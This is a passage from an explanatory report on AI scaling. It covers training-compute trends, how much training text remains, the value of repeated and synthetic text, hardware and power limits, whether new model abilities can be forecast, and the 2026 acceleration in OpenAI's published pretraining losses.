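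OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model makes every experiment slower and more expensive, and collecting good training problems takes months. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since late 2023. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments, still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

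All of this is inferred by outsiders, and the estimate of a tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. Developers were able to scale post-training compute about tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to equal it in eight months, and tripling it after that would require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected the savings to run out and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, a forecast that one can now check.

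*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) at its Stargate site in Texas. The estimate for the run, 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, is two to five times the range for GPT-4.5. It is also almost exactly what the AI Futures Project had forecast for GPT-5, but the run came a year later than forecast. Growth has not returned to the old pattern of a hundredfold per generation, which would have led to 2 × 10²⁹ operations two generations after GPT-4.

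Epoch AI had left open whether the extra compute would go into pretraining or reinforcement learning. At least a good part went into pretraining. Aidan Clark, a research vice president at OpenAI, said the company used the 100,000 GPUs for that stage, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### How much text is left

Larger pretraining runs need more text. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of public text good enough to train on, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on some of the text several times. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, still gives 300 trillion as the current figure and repeats the original projection that developers will have used all of this text by some point between 2026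 and 2032.

We can estimate roughly how near this is from the scaling rules in the previous section. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best number of tokens for a budget of C operations is the square root of 20C/6. A dense model with GPT-6 Astra's budget would be best trained on 56 trillion tokens, and one with 29 times that budget, or 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, on the full 300 trillion. Developers who train small models for longer, or who use mixtures of experts, reach 300 trillion tokens with less compute.

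Running out of fresh text would not halt pretraining, because a developer can still train a larger model on the same text. Chinchilla's formula, with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, gives an estimate of how much smaller the gains would be. Suppose a developer has trained a model of 15 trillion parameters on all 300 trillion tokens and now gets ten times the compute. The loss would fall by 0.0078 with unlimited text, and by 0.0069, almost nine tenths as much, if all the extra compute went into parameters. The next tenfold increase would bring only 60% of the improvement possible with unlimited text.

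This is probably too optimistic. It extends the formula to budgets tens of thousands of times larger than Chinchilla's and assumes, as the formula does, that a shortage of data hurts large and small models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this assumption by training models of several sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens, repeated many times. Having little text hurt larger models more. Under the law that Bryant and Liu propose, increasing a model's size past a certain point even makes it do worse on the same text, however much compute the developer has.

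### What repeated text is worth

The standard work on repetition is by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained about 400 models in 2023, with up to 9 billion parameters. They treated repeated tokens as worth some number of fresh ones:

D_eff = D × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*))]

Here D is the number of distinct tokens, r is the number of extra passes after the first, and D_eff is the amount of fresh text that would have been as useful as all the passes together. However many passes the model makes, the repeats are never worth more than R* times the original text. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate R* at about 15.4.

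For a developer with 10 trillion tokens, four passes over the data take as much compute as training on 40 trillion fresh tokens and are worth 37 trillion fresh ones. Sixteen passes are worth 106 trillion instead of 160 trillion. Forty passes are worth 152 trillion, and no number of passes is worth more than 164 trillion. The paper's advice that up to four passes are almost as good as new text became a rule of thumb.

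In 2026 that rule began to look too generous for large models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens and up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased ones. Their "compute-data" law puts D_eff in place of D in Chinchilla's formula and keeps the expression above, but R* is no longer constant. For repetition, they fitted

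R* = K × (D/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

with the natural logarithm of K equal to 10.93. Both exponents are negative, so repetition is worth less for larger models and for models that already have plenty of text per parameter.

At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the formula gives an R* of 4.0 for a model with 600 million parameters and 2.1 for one with 3 billion. For the 3-billion model, four passes are therefore worth 2.6 times the original text rather than 3.7 times. For a model with 70 billion parameters, R* is 0.57, so even endless repetition would add less than one fresh copy of the text. Qin and colleagues recommend about four passes only for models near 3 billion parameters and near Chinchilla's ratio, and fewer for larger models. Larger models may gain less from repetition because they learn more on the first pass.

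The 70-billion figure deserves little weight because every model in the experiments was less than a hundredth of that size. The exponent on N could also be anywhere from −0.35 to −0.55. The direction of the effect is better supported than its strength, and Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of data hurts larger models more.

Repetition does harm when the model begins to memorize the text. Training methods that discourage this are called regularization. A common one is weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, so that they stay large only if they capture patterns that keep recurring. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 257 million parameters repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its loss on new text was 3.88 with weight decay at the usual strength, and 3.42 with much stronger weight decay and the other settings tuned to match.

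They then added a second task to the training, in which the model also predicts each next token from a copy of the text with random words blanked out. The blanks make exact memory of a passage less useful. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method has the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much distinct text. It takes extra computation, so it makes sense only for a developer who has more compute than text. If gains of this kind hold when the training text grows from a few hundred million tokens to tens of trillions, they could postpone the exhaustion of text by months.

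### Synthetic text

A developer can also have a model write new training text. Most of the evidence that this helps comes from rewriting existing documents. Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maini and colleagues, which found that rephrasing web pages into more structured styles made pretraining about three times faster. In a controlled comparison by Kang and colleagues from 2025, models trained five to ten times faster on a mix with about 30% rephrased text than on ordinary text.

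Qin and colleagues' own results are much less encouraging. They had a small model rewrite each document in up to 16 versions, such as questions and answers or tables. At Chinchilla's ratio, training on the paraphrases worked clearly better than plain repetition for models below 50 million parameters and clearly worse for those above 190 million. By their fitted law, paraphrasing has almost no effect on models of 7 billion parameters or more.

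The studies measure different things. A model can learn faster from tidier text without ultimately learning more from it, in which case rewriting saves compute but does not extend the supply of training text. The paraphrasing model was also weak, with 1.7 billion parameters, and a much stronger model can add knowledge and reasoning that the original page lacked. But that knowledge comes from the stronger model's own training. Epoch AI notes that when a large model writes text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the larger model's. Qin and colleagues did not count even the compute used to write the paraphrases.

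Synthetic text is most promising where a program can check it, as with code and mathematics. Developers can then generate a nearly endless supply of correct examples, but only in those fields. It is still unclear how far synthetic text can replace human writing in general pretraining at the frontier, because no one has published a controlled test at that scale.

### Chips, power and money

Companies are already building the hardware for much larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Musk's SpaceXAI and has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Meta got about 40% of that when it trained Llama 3. At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 could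 do 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations in three months, five times the total for GPT-6 Astra, and Hyperion could do 3.5 × 10²⁸ in nine months. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses the same kind of calculation to estimate that Microsoft's site in Wisconsin will be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027.

Epoch AI's projection to 2030 is the most careful available for power. Epoch AI assumes runs of two to nine months at single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts, a size for which companies had already discussed plans. It calculates that such sites could support runs of between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10 to 300 times Astra's. Spreading a run over several regions would ease the limit on power at any one site. Companies now build gigawatt-scale centers in about two years, so construction time is not much of an obstacle.

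Such sites are expensive. Amazon's center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. At the same price per gigawatt, a 5-gigawatt site would cost $160 billion. If the cost of training runs keeps growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million in mid-2025, a single run in mid-2030 will cost over $260 billion. Total worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

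The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training runs have grown since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown their compute faster than that because they started with a small share of the world's chips and have been increasing it. Epoch AI points out that this can last only a few years. Once they hold most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as production, and speeding up production from today's level would take "dramatic economic changes".

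Developers have also made their runs longer, by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Epoch AI argues that a run of more than about nine months is uneconomic, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer would do better to start later. On current trends, the longest runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If runs stop getting longer, the fivefold annual growth in training compute will slow to 3.6-fold.

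Finally, companies also need their chips for work other than training. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have used about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which "would be pretty irresponsible" because the company needed them to serve users and run experiments. The training run for GPT-6 Astra came close to that size once OpenAI had more and better chips.

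### Which limit is likely to come first

The table starts from GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and assumes three rates of growth: the rate of chip production, the rate between GPT-4 and Astra, and the long-run trend. The last column shows when a compute-optimal dense model would need 300 trillion tokens.

| Growth per year | Largest run at the end of 2030 (FLOP) | Text runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 5 × 10²⁸ | mid-2030 |
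| 3-fold | 1 × 10²⁹ | late 2029 |
| 5-fold | 1 × 10³⁰ | late 2028 |

Growth at the long-run trend would exceed what even a 5-gigawatt site could support by 2030, while the slower rates would stay within the range. So money and chip supply will most likely be the first limits, in the next two or three years, and will slow the growth of training runs to between 2.5-fold and 3.6-fold a year without stopping it. Fresh text would run short toward the end of the decade, and power at a single site would become a limit at about the same time or later.

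Some evidence suggests that data is the first limit on growth. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, summarized an interview in which members of the GPT-4.5 team said they were "no longer compute constrained" on their best models. In its summary, the company describes high-quality data as the new bottleneck. OpenAI did a larger pretraining run within about 18 months, so the shortage was not severe enough to prevent one, though it may have reduced the gains from that run.

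The order in which training would reach these limits is uncertain. The estimate of the text supply could be three times too high or too low, which would shift the dates in the last column by one to two and a half years. If reinforcement learning made up a larger share of training, the text would last longer, because that stage uses problems instead of documents. Investors could also lose patience well before training reaches any physical limit, and extrapolating past trends would not predict this.

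Training runs could also jump in size suddenly. GPT-6 Astra used only a fraction of the capacity now available at the largest single site. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that companies were building data centers faster than they were enlarging their training runs, so growth "could come back with a vengeance". A company could exceed the current record several times over with hardware already running if it diverted most of its chips from users and experiments for three months.

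## Can new abilities be predicted before a larger model is trained?

A developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can usually forecast the finished model's loss well. Forecasting particular abilities, such as doing arithmetic or writing a working program, is a separate problem, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how well anyone can do it.

### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss

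The best-known forecast of loss is in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023). OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4 and fitted their final losses to

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right, the largest of them took no more than about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 took. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run, and the final loss landed almost exactly on the curve. The test text was OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

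OpenAI's extrapolation was much longer than DeepMind's for Chinchilla, which covered a factor of almost 200. It worked because OpenAI kept its method the same. A developer that changes its training data or model design has to repeat the small experiments, because the old constants may no longer apply.

### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. When test scores are plotted against training compute, small models score no better than random guessing, and past some size the scores rise well above it. The small models' scores therefore showed no trend that could be extended to predict the rise. The paper collected dozens of cases from published results, and the table lists some of them with the scale at which each ability appeared.

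| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving math word problems by writing out the reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions (part of MMLU) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
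| Answering truthfully where people often go wrong (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3, given one example, did no better than chance on Word in Context. They suspected that the cause was the model's design or its training goal of predicting only the next token, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute, so GPT-3's developers had misjudged what more scale would do.

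Some techniques also work only above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) did no better than asking for the answer directly until models were trained with about 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but helped at 68 billion. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from instruction fine-tuning in smaller models of a different design, so these thresholds are not fixed. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower them.

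How well a model does arithmetic can depend heavily on how people prompt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually as they grew. No chart of scores against compute could have predicted that someone would think of this technique.

### Does the scoring create the jump?

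In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that emergent abilities might be a mirage caused by the choice of score, an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* summarizes. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, so the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. If p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from about 11% to 60%. A moderate improvement on each token can therefore look like a new ability.

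| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Score on 10-token answers | Score on 100-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

Small tests make the effect worse. At p = 0.5, the model gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it will most likely score zero on a test with 200 questions. Progress from 0.2 to 0.5 would not show up in the score. If researchers instead plot a continuous measure, such as the probability each model gives to the correct tokens, the same models improve smoothly.

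Wei and colleagues had already found that, for six of the emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They also warned that exact matching could make gradual gains look like emergence. The two papers disagree less about the data than about how much the scoring explains. Wei and colleagues thought it was "at best an incomplete explanation", because abilities also emerged on tasks where the model only has to pick one of a few given answers. In Word in Context, for example, the answer is yes or no, so there is no long string of tokens to get right.

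The scoring argument also explains results after the fact better than it forecasts them. To predict when a model will master a task, a developer would have to know precisely how p, the chance of getting each step right, will rise on that task. Suppose the task takes 50 steps and the developer expects the next model to get each step right 95% of the time, give or take two percentage points. The predicted success rate for the whole task is then 8%, with a range from 3% to 22%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful because one wrong step can spoil all the later ones, and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake.

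Besides, many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Partial credit would give useful warning that a model is getting closer, but a user or a safety team mostly needs to know when it will be able to complete the whole task. A jump in the rate of complete success matters in practice even if p rose smoothly.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

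Scores on multiple-choice tests have been notoriously difficult to forecast, even though the tests require no long answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified a reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They used five families of openly released models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve well-known benchmarks.

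To score a multiple-choice question, test software first reads the probability that the model gives to the correct choice, out of everything it could have written. It then divides this by the total probability of all the listed choices, and marks the question right if the correct choice has the largest share. For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result of each step tracked training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the probability of the correct choice had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. After the division, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking the answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

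Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong choices. For example, a small model might give the correct choice a probability of 1% and its strongest rival 0.5%, while a larger model gives them 2% and 3%. The correct choice has become twice as probable, but the larger model gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong choice too, which the loss on correct answers doesn't measure.

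This finding weakens the hope that smoother scores would make abilities predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer and gives credit for getting closer, but it recovered almost none of the lost correlation. The finding may also explain some of the sudden jumps on yes-or-no tasks, where a model stays near chance until it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, although the paper did not test those cases.

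The correlations are for single questions, and some of the noise cancels out in a total score. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues (2024), who found that individual tasks were hard to predict but an average over dozens of benchmarks followed a clearer trend. A forecast that the next model will be better overall is therefore better supported than a forecast that it will be able to do a particular task.

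### Fitting scores directly to compute

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems on which software checks whether the model's code works. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate in smaller runs and extrapolated over a factor of 1,000 in compute. Using the logarithm makes rare successes count, because a rise in the pass rate on a problem from 0.1% to 1% is as large a gain as a rise from 10% to 100%.

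OpenAI's forecast was accurate for most of the problems, but it left out the 15 hardest. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem can get worse with scale even while the average improves smoothly.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, extended this approach to twelve benchmarks. Their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. Take an invented benchmark with α = 0.3 on which some model scores 0.2%. Each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, so the scores of successively larger models are 0.2%, 4%, 20%, 45%, 67% and 82%. On an ordinary chart that looks like an emergent ability, but one formula with two constants describes all of it.

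The formula is also consistent with the arithmetic of ten-token answers. If errors are independent, Q = pⁿ, so −log Q is n times −log p. If −log p falls as a power law in compute, −log Q falls with the same exponent, and a longer answer only makes A larger. Krajewski and colleagues chose their formula because it fitted the data and did not derive it this way, but the derivation shows how a score can jump and still be predictable.

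When fitted to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, the formula predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The error was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions (0.5 points), and largest on GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school math problems (5.6 points). An older method, which Meta used for Llama 3, first predicts the loss on the correct answers and then converts it to a score. It did worse because the errors of the two stages compound.

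At recent rates, the largest training runs grow by a factor of 6.7 in one to two years, so the test covers about the increase a developer would need for its next model. But the biggest models in the experiments used about 4 × 10²² operations, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more than 20,000 times higher. The formula also covers only pretraining, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. It can therefore extend a trend that has begun, but there is no data to fit for an ability that every existing model lacks. Those are the abilities people worry about when they call emergence a safety problem.

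*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network, because some scores improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. The network is trained on the records of publicly available models to predict how a score will develop. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. But it requires earlier scores from the same model, so it can forecast the rest of a training run but not a run that hasn't started.

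### What a developer can know in advance

In November 2026, Pachocki published a graph recording OpenAI's pretraining losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wants to halt the development of more capable AI, responded in a post that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the graph's loss axis (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

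Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim goes a little too far. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss and its performance on most of HumanEval, so it roughly predicted how well a model at that loss would write short programs. But smaller models could already solve many of those problems some of the time. Nothing in the research above contradicts Yudkowsky about abilities that no model had yet shown. Forecasts of what models will score by a given date have also been wrong. Chinchilla beat the MMLU score that forecasters had expected for a date more than a year away.

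The best argument against Yudkowsky's pessimism is that loss is highly informative about ability, at least for one developer's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) provides evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities as long as the mix of training text stays the same, even if they differ in size or training length or have randomly varied designs. Each task has its own curve relating ability to loss, and a model's loss determines where it falls on that curve.

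Prediction is difficult because a developer has seen each curve only as far as its best existing model. The same paper reports that the curves are not always predictable, and that on some tasks lower loss goes with worse performance. Du and colleagues (2024) found that abilities became predictable only after the loss had fallen below a certain level. If that is generally true, a developer can find that level only by training a model that passes it.

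The curves also shift as post-training improves. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) looks at the scores of openly released reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose over time about half as fast as the best scores among all openly released reasoning models. OpenAI's record is consistent with this, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses but came out almost three years apart. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models. Even so, a forecast of what a model will be able to do in a year has to allow for gains from methods not yet invented.

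A developer planning a larger run can know that the loss will be lower and expect a stronger model overall. It can also estimate scores on tests where its current models have some success. But it can't reliably predict which new abilities will appear, or rule out a dangerous one. One argument for a pause is that a dangerous ability may appear in the next model or only several models later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps in ability are.

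More sensitive tests can reduce the uncertainty about new abilities. A safety team that runs each task thousands of times, and scores the separate steps as well as the final result, can detect an ability while the success rate is still one in a thousand. The team can also test the model at intervals during training, while there is still time to stop the run.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a warning system that predicts when in a training run an ability will appear, with a margin of error. To test for false alarms, the researchers made 18 runs in which the ability could never develop, by removing the necessary data or changing the model's design. The system raised no alarms, but with only 18 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%. Someone also has to tell the system which ability to look for. Wei and colleagues pointed out that developers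 don't train models for most of the tasks people later prompt them to do, and that nobody is likely to know the full range of those tasks.

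## Did gains from pretraining stall in 2024 and speed up in 2026?

In November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg soon reported similar trouble at other developers, including Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had leveled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered on social media that "there is no wall". A month later, Sutskever told a research conference that pretraining in its current form would end, because there is only one internet to train on.

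Nobody outside the companies could check these reports, which rarely said what had gone wrong. The loss might have been falling more slowly than scaling laws predict, which would mean the method itself was failing. Or it might have been falling as predicted while the models didn't seem much better to their users.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and charged 30 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, its standard model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI reported launch scores of 37% for GPT-4.5, 9% for GPT-4o and 87% for o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering. A much larger pretraining run had clearly improved on GPT-4o's score, but reinforcement learning had raised a small model's score much further at a fraction of the price. Many commentators took this as confirmation that pretraining had hit a wall. In April, OpenAI announced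 that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API for software developers.

### OpenAI's loss record

The first direct evidence came on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 to support his proposal for common limits. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) endorse the proposal with reservations in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Pachocki wrote that he gave publishing the losses some thought because they show competitors where OpenAI stands.

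All the figures come from the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives the values for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the unnamed model in the last row. The others are from *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply. The perplexities are calculated from the losses.

| Model | Released | Loss | Perplexity |
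|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| Unnamed model | 2026 | 0.76 | 2.14 |

According to Pachocki, the model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. A loss of 0.693 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain about each token of code as about a coin toss. The range is Pachocki's judgment, since forecasting research provides no basis for expecting particular abilities there.

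Raschka took the chart as support for his view that pretraining had never plateaued and had only become boring compared with reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz instead pointed to the nearly flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and concluded that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training.

Both have a point, because the flat stretch is weak evidence about whether larger runs still worked. The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are so close that the three probably share the same base model, or nearly the same one. If so, OpenAI was applying new post-training to an old base, and the points on the chart don't represent separate attempts to improve pretraining.

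GPT-4.5 was a real attempt to scale up pretraining. It used perhaps 10 to 25 times the compute of GPT-4, and its loss was 0.034 lower. Chinchilla's formula, with the corrected constants, predicts a fall of 0.03 to 0.04 for that increase. The close match is partly luck, since the formula describes web text and OpenAI measured loss on code. The prediction also leaves out any improvement in training methods over the two years between the models, so OpenAI may well have hoped for more. But the result would be unlikely if the scaling law had stopped working. GPT-4.5 disappointed people mainly because reinforcement learning had become a much cheaper way to get better answers.

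### How sharp was the break in 2026?

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, analyzed the figures two days after OpenAI published them. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham plotted the losses of the 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best-fitting breakpoint was in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

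Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on whether the later rate is real and whether it will last.

The figure of 7.1 is imprecise. METR also gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). At least seven of the 13 models came out before the breakpoint, so at most six determine the steep line. If several of the earlier models share a base, they flatten the earlier line without adding much information.

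Part of the fall in 2026 also only reversed an earlier rise. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, released in 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5 had a year or more earlier. Looking only at record lows corrects for this. The record fell from 0.91 to 0.876 between March 2023 and February 2025, or 0.017 a year. If the model at 0.76 dates from autumn 2026, the record has since fallen by about 0.07 a year, roughly four times as fast. That is still a large acceleration, at the bottom of METR's range.

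OpenAI's loss had fallen quickly before, dropping by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most about a year apart. Given that earlier drop, the slow years from 2023 to 2025 look as unusual as the fast year that followed.

### A backlog of research

The LessWrong commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that well-known events explain most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used available computing power for which it had previously lacked a worthwhile training run.

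The timing fits the backlog explanation. gw estimates that five to six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so there was time for a few overlapping runs. gw calls the backlog the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average. If 2026 was mostly a matter of catching up, progress should slow to around that rate once the backlog runs out, and OpenAI would need well over a year to get from 0.76 to 0.70. There is no sign of a slowdown so far, since OpenAI's internal model from November has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2. But that is only one more model, and the backlog may not have run out yet.

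### Larger clusters

GPT-6 Astra used an estimated two to five times the compute of GPT-4.5. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 took at least ten times the compute and lowered the loss by 0.034, so a further increase of two to five times should have lowered it by less. But the loss fell by 0.116 between GPT-4.5 and the model with a loss of 0.76. Extra compute explains less than a third of that drop, unless GPT-4.5 was an unusually poor run, which is possible given gw's account.

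Anthropic's experience also supports this. Some of the 2026 Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations advanced the frontier, according to a statement by the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). His statement doesn't cover unreleased models, so Anthropic's newest models may have used far more operations.

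That leaves better methods and better training data as the main causes, and a backlog of research would consist of both. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text improved efficiency more than better model designs and training procedures did.

### Research done by AI

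A more worrying possibility is that AI models have begun to speed up the research that produces their successors. If so, each generation could make the next arrive sooner, whereas a speedup that came from a backlog would end once the backlog was used up.

The timing is evidence against this explanation for the start of the break. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Models released around February were based on research from 2025, when the share was presumably no higher. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and doesn't cover OpenAI. An AI can also help a good deal with research without leading it.

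The effect of coding agents also seems too small to explain a sevenfold acceleration, though it could account for part of a fourfold one. On METR's *Notes* page, Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents plausibly more than double the output of individual researchers at Anthropic, whose staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Doubling every researcher's output would at most double the rate of progress, and would probably raise it by less, because experiments also take computing power and time.

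Pachocki himself expects the big effect to come later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. AI assistance may therefore have added to the later part of the fall in 2026 and could matter much more next year, but the backlog better explains how the fall began.

### Measurement error

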